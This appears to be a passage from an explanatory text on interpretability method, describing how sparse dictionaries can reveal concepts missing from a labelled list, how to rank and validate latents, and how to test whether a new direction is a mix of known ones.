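A list of labelled concepts has a gap when the model uses a concept that isn't on it. A dictionary can reveal the gap only if it has a latent for the missing concept, so its training text has to contain the concept often enough, as the conversations did for refusal in Qwen. Researchers would also need to know how well the dictionary found known concepts of similar frequency, compared with a dictionary that has a random encoder.

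Someone then has to notice the latent among tens of thousands. This requires ranking latents by a criterion that doesn't assume which concept will turn up, such as how well they separate two butterfly subspecies or predict clicks. The search upstream of Gemma's refusal direction did this, and it found latents for the apocalypse in response to a question about bacteria. The latent's description also has to hold on new text, because a description based on a few examples can change with the examples.

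Researchers can then test the proposed concept without relying on the dictionary. They can collect new examples of the concept, compute a labelled direction from them, and check whether adding or removing that direction changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. If the labelled direction has the predicted effect and the latent doesn't, the dictionary was still useful for suggesting the concept.

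The last check is whether the concept is new. A latent with an unfamiliar description may be a combination of directions already on the list, as the Einstein latent was largely a mixture of science, fame and Germany. The coverage measure from the emotion studies can test for this. Fifty listed directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would cover about 2% of a random vector. If they cover 60% of the new direction, it is mostly a combination of directions already on the list.
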